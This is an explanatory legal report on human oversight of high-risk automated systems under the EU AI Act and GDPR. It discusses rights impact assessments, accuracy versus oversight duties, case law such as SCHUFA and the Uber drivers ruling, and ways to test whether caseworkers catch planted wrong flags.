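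The cases also expose a gap in the AI Act. Under Article 3, an AI system must infer from its inputs how to generate an output, and software that only divides a year's income by 26 probably does not. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), argues for a broad reading of the definition because simple systems can also discriminate and do serious damage. For example, it says authorities might wrongly exclude logistic regression, a basic statistical method for estimating probabilities. Even a broad reading might not cover Robodebt, whose victims would then have to rely on administrative and data protection law.

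### The fundamental rights impact assessment

For systems that the Act does cover, Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effect on people's rights before first use. The duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, if they use an Annex III system for anything other than critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to score creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The housing benefit agency must therefore do this assessment, while a furniture company that sorts CVs with AI normally does not have to.

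The assessment must describe:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- the categories of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those people
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes, and must send the results to the market surveillance authority. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the form deployers will have to use. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft is open for comment until 15 January 2027, and the assessment duty begins on 2 December 2027.

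Article 27 does not explain how to judge whether a risk is serious, but *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) offers a method. It gives each affected right its own rating of low, medium, high or very high. The assessor judges likelihood from how probable the harm is and how many people it could reach, and severity from how grave the harm would be and how hard it would be to reverse. Likelihood and severity together determine the rating. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, also led the group that developed an assessment model for Catalonia, according to an interview by the Catalan data protection authority (APDCAT, *Entrevista Alessandro Mantelero FRIA*).

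The assessor does not average the ratings or let a low risk to one right make up for a high risk to another. Suppose the Dutch tax authority had used this method in 2013, before it introduced its risk model. It might reasonably have reached these ratings:

| Right | Likelihood | Severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Very high, since nationality is an input | High | Very high |
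| Hearing and reasons | Very high, since parents get no reasons | High | Very high |
| Social assistance | Medium | Very high, since parents may owe a year's benefit | High |
| Family life | Low, since few families would break up | Very high, since this is hard to reverse | Medium |

If low counts as 1 and very high as 4, the average rating is 3.25. The authority could lower it to about 2.3, without improving anything for any parent, by adding three rights that the model barely affects, such as freedom of religion, and rating each one low.

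Rating each right separately also shows which safeguards are still missing. If the authority removed nationality from the model, the risk to equal treatment might fall only to medium, because other inputs could still act as proxies for it. The risk to the right to a hearing would stay very high until the authority told parents what it suspected and let them answer before it stopped payments. To protect the right to social assistance, the authority would have to limit any repayment to the part of the benefit that a parent could not justify.

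### Criticisms of rights assessments

Even Mantelero's method adds up harm across people to some extent. Likelihood depends partly on how many people the harm could reach, so family life gets only a medium rating in the Dutch example, although the families concerned would suffer the gravest harm. This is useful for deciding which risk to deal with first, but harder to reconcile with the idea that each person holds the right. An authority that acted only on ratings of high and above would leave those families unprotected.

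Article 9 of the Act relies on the product safety idea of acceptable risk, which Mantelero sees as in tension with fundamental rights. Engineers may accept a small risk of injury once further protection becomes unreasonable. But a public body that limits someone's right needs a legal justification, even if the limit affects few people.

Poorly designed forms are another problem. Mantelero criticises questionnaires that collect answers without a way to judge how serious they are, and tools that turn the answers into a single score. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, similarly warns deployers against treating the assessment as a checklist. The Commission's draft template is a questionnaire that it plans to turn into an automated online tool. This will save small agencies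 work, but it could also make it easier to complete the form without thinking about the claimants. Software does not have to reduce everything to one score, however. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes a free tool, released by the Catalan authority in October 2026, that keeps four risk indicators for each affected right.

Deployers also have little experience assessing fundamental rights. FRA interviewed providers and deployers of potentially high-risk systems between summer 2024 and early 2025, and found none that assessed these rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical matters and legal or business risks, though some also tested for bias. Many were waiting for official guidance, so practice may have improved since. Data protection assessments may not be an adequate substitute. Rijo (2026), in *Commission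 rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that Mantelero (2026) argues in his advice for EU-funded researchers, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, that these assessments pay limited attention to other rights in practice.

A good assessment can still fail if the deployer ignores it. The Dutch committee found that authorities had disregarded legal frameworks and not applied existing safeguards. In Australia, government lawyers had warned in 2014, before Robodebt began, that income averaging did not comply with the law. Article 27 requires a deployer to notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results, but does not require it to wait for approval before using the system.

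## Whether good performance alone can satisfy the law

Robodebt and MiDAS were inaccurate as well as unfair, so they don't show how the law should treat a system that is almost always right. The EU AI Act gives the provider of such a system some room to do less, but a test score does not replace duties such as oversight, logging and documentation. This holds even if the provider argues that those duties exist to deal with errors and that its system makes hardly any.

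### The argument from the text

The legal argument runs as follows:

1. A high-risk system must meet all the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, because Article 8 applies them together.
2. Accuracy is only one of those requirements, and it shares Article 15 with robustness and cybersecurity.
3. Under Article 14(2), human oversight deals with risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements.
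4. A high accuracy score therefore cannot replace the rest.

Article 8 supports the first premise because it obliges high-risk systems to comply with the requirements, taking into account their intended purpose and the state of the art. Those two considerations affect how a particular product complies, but they don't let a provider skip a requirement. An opponent would do better to cite Article 9(4), which asks providers to find an appropriate balance between the measures they use to fulfil the requirements. A provider may therefore put less effort into one measure if another already controls the same risk, but it must still fulfil every requirement.

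The second premise is clear from Article 15, although it does not say what level of accuracy is "appropriate". Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, proposes that a system should be at least as accurate as the average person who does the same task, or as a conventional technical system if a better one is in common use. A system that meets this benchmark could receive a presumption of conformity. Meeting it would settle whether the housing benefit agency's fraud model is accurate enough, but not whether a caseworker can understand or override a flag.

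Schnurr also points out that interpretable models are often less accurate than "black-box" models because they have to simplify complex patterns. A provider that pursues the highest possible score may therefore end up with a model whose flags caseworkers cannot interpret, which would make Articles 13 and 14 harder to meet.

The third premise is slightly too narrow. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements". The words "in particular" make persistent risks the main target, but not the only one. Oversight also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a housing office using fraud scores to decide which tenants to evict. A test of how well the model finds fraud cannot show whether it is fit for deciding evictions.

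The first two premises are enough to establish the conclusion. The third adds a reason for the rule. Legislators expected some risk to remain after a provider had made its system accurate, and they wanted people to be able to deal with that risk.

### Whether oversight can shrink as performance improves

Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Under Article 14(4), the people overseeing a system must be able to do things such as interpret and override its outputs, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that a more accurate system is less risky and so needs less oversight.

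This is partly right. In the earlier housing benefit example, 100 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent, and the model caught 90 of them. Suppose a caseworker spends one hour on each flagged file and always recognises an honest claimant.

| Honest claimants wrongly flagged | False flags per month | All flags per month | Hours of review per honest claimant cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 495 | 585 | 1.2 |
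| 0.1% | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 90 | 910 |

It is reasonable to spend ten hours of work to keep an honest person from losing rent money, but much harder to justify spending 910. At that error rate, the agency could reasonably review a random sample of files and rely on claimants' own replies, as long as it asked for them before stopping any payments. Better performance can therefore change both the amount and the form of oversight.

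But autonomy and the severity of errors also matter under Article 14(3). Organisations tend to give more autonomy to systems they trust, and more autonomy calls for stronger oversight. An agency that connected its excellent model directly to the payment system would have fewer errors, but no caseworker to notice them. An error rate of 0.001% may be tolerable for a housing benefit check that claimants can respond to, but not for a surgical robot that makes thousands of movements in each operation.

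Article 14(1) also sets a minimum duty to design a system that people can effectively oversee. The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" qualifies the list of abilities in Article 14(4), but not this duty. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14(5) also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it, however rarely the software is wrong. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this rule where two checks are deemed disproportionate.

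The proportionality objection therefore succeeds against requiring a person to check every output of every system, but it does not justify having no oversight.

### The Article 6(3) exemption

A provider could also try to avoid the requirements altogether by showing that its system is not high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, and the provider of a very accurate model might think it qualifies. The European Commission rejects this idea in its draft classification guidelines of May 2026. In its view there is no separate test of how risky a system is, and a provider can use the exemption only if the system is intended for one of four kinds of task:

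- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in it
- detecting patterns or deviations in past human decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- preparing for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that apply to a benefit claim

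None of these conditions concerns accuracy. Software that finds duplicate documents can qualify even if it misses many duplicates, while a fraud model that never made a mistake would still be high-risk because it profiles claimants.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) also interprets the draft as leaving no general exemption for low-risk systems. The wording of Article 6(3) favours this reading, which the Commission shares, because the exemption applies where any of the four conditions "is fulfilled". A provider could still argue that the four tasks are only examples, since the article first refers to significant risk.

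The draft guidelines are equally strict when a human reviews the system's output. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, and having a caseworker make the final decision does not change that purpose. Human involvement can help only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. A tool that recommends a result in a particular case is not preparatory, even if a person can reject the recommendation.

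Small differences in what a system does can determine whether it is exempt. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, lists software that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's inputs as exempt. A tool that looks for deviations in past hiring decisions may also be exempt, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, because that is profiling. Providers cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules. If the modules' joint outputs materially influence a decision about someone, the Commission treats them as one system. This also applies to AI agents working together.

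The guidelines are not final. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation and the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), a summary of a meeting with member states on 18 November, does not list the guidelines among the topics. Six days later, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported no adoption. Even the final version will not be binding. The Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

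### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

The Court has not yet ruled on the AI Act's high-risk duties, but it has ruled on automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

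The article has three exceptions, and none of them is for accurate systems. An organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

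An organisation might escape Article 22 by saying a person made the final decision. The Court limited this defence in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bank could say it did not know how the score was calculated, the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the applicant would have no protection.

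The Court's reasoning did not depend on whether the score was accurate. A more accurate score may even be more likely to fall under Article 22, because lenders have more reason to follow it. But the Court did not ban credit scoring or say how much reliance counts as "strongly", and it left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The Court held that people in this position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency actually applied to their data. Giving the customer a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might.

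The credit agency cannot refuse to explain a result by arguing that its results are usually right, because the customer needs the explanation to check their own result. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The ruling does not require the agency to publish its algorithm or guarantee anyone a contract.

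### *Ligue des droits humains* and *Bridges*

Two rulings about screening by public authorities deal more directly with error rates. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a Belgian human rights group challenged the system under which airlines send passengers' booking data to special police units. The units automatically check the data against databases and preset criteria to look for people involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff who reviewed the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of six were false positives.

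The Court of Justice nevertheless upheld the EU directive behind the system in June 2022, but interpreted it strictly. It held that the system's suitability essentially depended on staff properly checking each match. Member states must give staff clear rules for these checks, and authorities must give the result of the human review priority over the automated one. Authorities may not take a decision that seriously harms a passenger based on the automated result alone.

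The Court also ruled out machine learning that changes its own assessment criteria without human intervention and review. It did so partly because such systems can be too opaque for anyone to find out why they flagged a passenger, who would then be unable to challenge the match effectively in court.

A much more accurate system would weaken the Court's argument about false positives, but not its argument about opacity. A wrongly flagged passenger needs to know the reason whether the system makes three such errors a year or 3,000. However, the ruling is not a general precedent for human review of AI, because the Court was interpreting the directive's own requirement for individual review. The ruling also does not exclude a model that learned from data but then stays fixed.

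*Bridges v South Wales Police*, a 2020 ruling by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, shows that human review may not be enough either. The police used cameras in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and deleted the data of people who did not match. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected that the cameras had probably scanned him twice, in a shopping street and at a protest.

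The court found three faults. Officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The force's data protection impact assessment was deficient. The force had also not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, as its equality duty required. The force pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not think this satisfied the duty, partly because people also make mistakes identifying faces.

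Better test results would have helped with the equality duty, but officers would still have lacked clear rules on whom they could look for. The court did not find that the software was biased, and it rejected Bridges' claim that the interference with his privacy was disproportionate. The police could therefore use face recognition again if they adopted clearer rules and carried out proper checks.

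### Diabetic eye screening without a doctor

In one area of medicine, a regulator has accepted performance evidence in place of human review. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether the patient should see a specialist, without a clinician having to read the images.

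The main evidence was a trial with 900 participants at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, the researchers had set minimum targets of 85% for recall and 82.5% for specificity. Of the 819 people whose results they could analyse, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software flagged 173 of them and missed 25, so its recall was 87%. It cleared 556 of the other 621, for a specificity of 90%.

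The software missed one case in eight, yet the FDA's decision was sensible. Many people with diabetes do not get regular eye examinations, so the alternative to the software is often no screening. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that a person must check every high-risk output. But the FDA did not rely on the two percentages alone. The use it authorised came with several conditions:

- The software is for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and not for people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss.
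- Clinics must use a specified camera and train the staff who operate it.
- If the images are too poor, the software gives no result, and staff retake them or refer the patient.
- After a positive result, the patient sees an eye specialist, who makes the diagnosis before any treatment.
- After a negative result, the patient comes back for another test in 12 months.
- The manufacturer must determine which changes to the software could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

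The conditions suit the kinds of errors the test can make. A false positive sends the patient to a specialist unnecessarily. A false negative is more dangerous, but retinopathy usually develops slowly, so next year's test may still find it in time. A benefit agency that stops payments as soon as its model flags a claim gives honest claimants no comparable protection.

Article 14 of the AI Act would require the provider to design the software so that people can oversee it. A nurse could then refer a worried patient despite an all-clear, or a clinic could stop using the software if the share of positive results suddenly doubled. The article does not require a clinician to read each image, so screening could still be autonomous for most patients.

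### If accuracy were 100%

Even if the housing benefit agency's fraud model got all 3,000 of its test claims right, by the rule of three it could still get up to 0.1% of claims wrong in use. Drift could raise that rate, so all of the duties would still serve a purpose.

A harder case is a model that really never makes a mistake about fraud, as long as nobody misuses it or tampers with it.

| Duty | What would lose its purpose | What would remain |
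|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Measures against false flags and missed fraud | Measures against misuse and against excessive responses to correct flags |
| Data (Article 10) | Comparing error rates between groups | Checking that the model predicts the right thing and does not discriminate |
| Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | Tracing the causes of errors | Evidence of how the system works and how the agency uses it |
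| Transparency (Article 13) | Warnings about error rates | Instructions on what a flag means and what it is for |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Correcting wrong flags | Stopping misuse or a compromised system, and deciding not to act on a correct flag |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Further work on accuracy | Protection against tampering |
| Automated decisions (GDPR Article 22) | Contesting the finding of fraud | Contesting what the agency does about it |

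The middle column contains much of the work the law requires, so a provider is right to say that many of these duties exist because systems make errors. But nobody could know in advance that a model belonged in this category. An authority would need the documentation, and the agency would need to keep monitoring, to find out whether the model was as good as its provider believed.

The right-hand column would matter even if everyone knew the model was perfect. It would have mattered for the Dutch parents who really had made a mistake on a form. A caseworker can learn from a correct flag that a claimant broke the rules, but not whether the agency should demand back one month's benefit or a whole year's, or whether it should stop payments while the claimant has small children at home.

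### South Korea, the UK and US federal agencies

Other governments have written different rules, but none of the three compared here lets an organisation rely on performance alone.

| Jurisdiction | What the rules cover | Duties besides performance |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | "High-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, hiring, lending and public services | Risk management, explanations, user protection, human supervision and records |
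| United Kingdom | Significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| US federal agencies | AI that is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on rights or safety | Impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and appeals |

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, well before the EU's high-risk duties will. It is closest to the AI Act in structure, but shorter and milder. Companies have to explain results only as far as is technically feasible. The maximum administrative fine is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. The main list of duties for high-impact systems includes human supervision but no separate accuracy requirement.

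The UK has no general AI law. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with more permissive rules. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they provide the safeguards in the table, though stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so a decision with real human review falls outside these rules. Under the AI Act, by contrast, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class.

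The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, requires American federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, as one of several minimum practices. An agency that cannot meet these practices must stop using the system, but its chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The memorandum does not bind private companies, so an American bank's credit model falls under other laws.

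The British rules come closest to what a provider of a very accurate system might want, since they allow a system to decide first and a human to intervene on request. This may be enough when a loan is refused, but it is a weaker safeguard than a prior check when housing benefit is stopped, because the claimant may owe rent before anyone looks at the objection.

### Whether the EU's duties are excessive

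Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the July 2026 amendment mostly postponed the problems. The harmonised standards, most of which are still missing, are supposed to work across fields such as healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits hospitals may be almost meaningless for schools. There are also too few outside bodies qualified to assess products under several EU laws at once.

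Raposo does not think this complexity protects people. She argues that rules that are hard to apply lead to inconsistent results, and that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time. A small firm with a safer product could therefore lose to a large one with a better compliance department.

Much of this argument is persuasive, especially the part about standards. The shortage of outside assessors is a narrower problem, because it mainly affects medical devices and other regulated products.

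But Raposo's criticisms do not support replacing the duties with a performance test. She objects to unclear rules and unfinished standards, and a performance test would need clear standards even more. Someone would have to set a metric and a pass mark for every use, from melanoma checks to benefit fraud detection. Schnurr, who also worries about uncertainty and compliance costs, instead suggests separate guidelines for each risk domain. These could define appropriate accuracy for a hospital or a welfare office, and spare small providers some guesswork.

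Legislators could also cut paperwork, and a shorter technical file would probably not hurt claimants. But dropping the duty to make the fraud model's flags understandable would hurt them, because a caseworker who cannot tell why the model flagged a claim can hardly judge the claimant's answer.

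## What makes human oversight effective

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can "effectively" oversee, but it does not define the word. A caseworker may understand why a fraud model flagged a claim and still be unable to help the claimant, because the software has already stopped the payment or because the agency allows so little time per file that staff approve every flag.

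### Approving, monitoring and setting policy

People can oversee an AI system in three main ways. At the housing benefit agency, a caseworker could approve each suspension before the payment stops. Alternatively, the model could suspend payments by itself while a supervisor watches the suspensions come in and reverses any that look wrong. A head of service could also decide which claims the model may score and what score triggers a flag, then review the totals every month. Engineers often call these arrangements human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command.

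People in different roles catch different mistakes. A caseworker can notice that someone mistyped a claimant's working hours, but is unlikely to notice from single files that the model flags one ethnic group twice as often as another. The head of service can see that pattern in the totals, but not the typing mistake. The supervisor is best placed to spot a sudden change, such as 300 suspensions on a morning that normally has 20.

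*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight slightly differently, into real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight of performance over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a developer watches for drift and retrains the model, and a hospital compliance officer can order retraining after reading patients' reports. One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist may also tell the developer that the same mistake keeps recurring.

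Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. Having someone present is not enough. Suppose a clerk at the benefit agency has to click "confirm" before the software sends each suspension letter, but has no authority to hold a letter back. The clerk takes part in the process without overseeing it. An organisation can tell the difference by checking what happens when the person disagrees. If the letter goes out anyway, the agency has created what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but cannot do so.

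### The abilities listed in Article 14(4)

Under Article 14(3), a provider can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 then requires the deployer to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article prescribes particular features. For the fraud model, the two organisations could divide the work like this:

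| What overseers must be able to do | What the software company builds or supplies | What the agency arranges |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Error rates at realistic base rates, known failure cases and a display of unusual changes | Training on those limits, and time to watch the display |
| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs | Screens that do not present a score as proof of fraud | Practice with wrong flags, and workloads that leave time for doubt |
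| (c) Interpret outputs correctly | The meaning of the score, and the facts that raised it | Staff who know benefit law and can see the claimant's file |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | A way to cancel a flag that also restores the payment | Authority to cancel flags, and no penalty for doing so in good faith |

A further point, (e), covers intervening in the system's operation or stopping it.

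Point (b) names a psychological tendency, automation bias. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, consider this point out of place because it singles out one bias when many others, as well as exhaustion and low motivation, also affect oversight. Point (b) also requires only awareness, and a caseworker who knows that people trust scores too much can still trust them too much.

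Point (c) leaves out the system's inputs, which Sterz and colleagues say can be just as important to understand. If the model used last year's records, an explanation that lists "frequent changes in working hours" describes the model correctly but misleads the caseworker about the claimant.

A deployer can undermine point (d) even if the provider has built a working override. If accepting a flag takes one click and cancelling it takes a two-page report, staff who are unsure will tend to accept. The agency could avoid this by asking for a short reason in both cases.

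### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They propose four necessary conditions: the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Oversight can fail if even one is missing.

Suppose a caseworker at the benefit agency sees that a claimant is honest and marks the flag as wrong. The caseworker has the facts, is paying attention and wants to help. But the payment system acts directly on the model's output, so the mark has no effect and the payment stops. Sterz and colleagues call an option like this mark a pseudo-option. They distinguish it from a real but unattractive option, such as a stop button that would halt a whole production line. How much power an overseer needs depends on the system. The operator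 of a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider.

Now suppose the caseworker can cancel any flag, but the screen shows only a risk score of 0.83. A letter from the claimant's employer confirms the changes in working hours, but it is in another department's files. Even a careful and well-meaning caseworker will get this case wrong, because they can't see the letter. Making it available may not be enough. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers must also notice the information and interpret it correctly, which is harder if the letter is on page 40 of a scanned file.

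Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles. The controls work, the screens show every warning and the person wants to prevent accidents, but the job is so uneventful that almost anyone's mind would wander. When a warning appears, the overseer doesn't react. Telling the overseer to concentrate is unlikely to solve this, so the company would have to change the job, for example with shorter shifts. Someone who slams the stop button on reflex, milliseconds before a robot hits a worker, does not lack self-control and is still overseeing the robot effectively.

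Someone with all these advantages can still have the wrong motives. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Conflicting duties are a more ordinary problem. A personnel manager who has to correct unfair rankings, but whose main job is to interview only the best candidates, may be reluctant to invite people the software ranked low. At the benefit agency, a bonus for each closed file would reward caseworkers for accepting flags quickly.

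Employers can influence motives to some extent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, suggests that more motivating and satisfying work makes suitable intentions more likely, though such work cannot rule out ill will. Psychologists associate motivation with varied tasks, autonomy, feedback and a sense that the work matters. A caseworker who only clicks through flags gets little of these. The agency could let each caseworker call claimants, follow a case to its end and later learn which of their own decisions were right.

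The four conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for predicting whether it will work. "Sufficient" knowledge means enough to reduce the risk, so an agency can tell whether its caseworkers have it only by checking their results. It can also be hard to tell after an accident which condition was missing. The remote assistant who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals had the power to keep the car waiting, but may have lacked a clear view or not been paying attention. The remedy depends on which it was, because a better camera would not help an inattentive assistant.

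### The Uber drivers ruling

The duties in Article 14 do not apply yet, but courts have already had to decide when human involvement is real, because the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this on 4 April 2023 in a case brought by four Uber drivers. Uber had permanently closed their accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them their income from the platform.

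Uber said its software only detected possible fraud, using dozens of rules, and that employees made the final decision. A risk team in Kraków investigated each signal, and internal protocols required staff to analyse facts beyond the software's information. Two team members had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

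The appeal court overturned that finding for three of the drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court ruled that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them respond. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that the fourth driver's case ended differently because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The court found that the interview made real human intervention plausible.

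The interview is therefore the clearest example of what would have counted. The court also noted that Uber gave no concrete examples or numbers of cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the ruling, explains that under European data protection guidelines the reviewer must also have the authority and competence to change the decision. Uber's requirement that two people agree did not make up for the missing evidence. Its case would have been much stronger with a record of what each reviewer examined beyond the fraud signal, what the driver said in reply, and how often reviewers rejected a signal.

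The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, so it does not establish that the employees never looked at the files. It also does not settle whether their reviews were any good. A reviewer could interview every driver, consider the answers honestly and still miss half of the false accusations. Such a review would be real human involvement under the GDPR, but it might not be effective oversight under the AI Act.

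In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over other deactivations. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French authority that cooperated on the case, says these deactivations involved no human intervention. They included temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that its policies include human reviews and that it will appeal.

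### Checklists and planted errors

An authority can check whether human oversight works by inspecting the arrangements or by observing the results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick off, such as whether overseers have been trained on the system's limits or whether there is a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist developed with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, with 94 items and 488 guiding questions on Articles 9 to 15 and the technical documentation. One of the questions, on Article 14(4)(c), is what information and tools the provider supplies to help recruiters interpret the outputs.

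Checklists are relatively cheap and show whether basic arrangements exist. An auditor who finds that caseworkers have no way to cancel a flag can conclude that oversight is inadequate without running an experiment. But a training certificate does not show that a caseworker can recognise a wrong flag. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, distinguish controls, which examine processes and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven of their checks for human agency and oversight, such as whether an operator can take over at any time, are controls, while their checks for robustness include several tests.

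To test oversight directly, the benefit agency could plant errors. Suppose it takes 100 closed cases in which it has established the truth, disguises them and mixes them into caseworkers' normal work. The model has flagged all 100, but only 50 of the claimants committed fraud. Two caseworkers might get these results:

| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags cancelled, out of 50 | 45 | 30 |
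| Correct flags cancelled, out of 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 55 | 75 |
| Ability to tell them apart (*d′*) | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Caseworker A catches more of the planted errors, but only by cancelling almost every flag. The test therefore has to include correct flags too. Signal detection theory, which Gaube and colleagues apply to oversight, separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the willingness to act. The usual measure of that ability is

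*d′* = *z*(share of wrong flags cancelled) − *z*(share of correct flags cancelled)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A caseworker who cancels flags at random has a *d′* of about zero, no matter how many they cancel.

With so few files, the results are imprecise. Caseworker B cancelled 60% of the wrong flags, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 74%. The agency could get a better estimate by testing more files or pooling the results of several caseworkers.

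The evidence the agency needs also depends on what it claims. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding kinds of effectiveness. A person may take over when the system fails, detect and correct its errors, or work with it to get better results than either would alone. The planted files measure error detection. To show that caseworkers and the model do better together, the agency would also have to compare their joint results with those of the model alone and of caseworkers who never see its flags.

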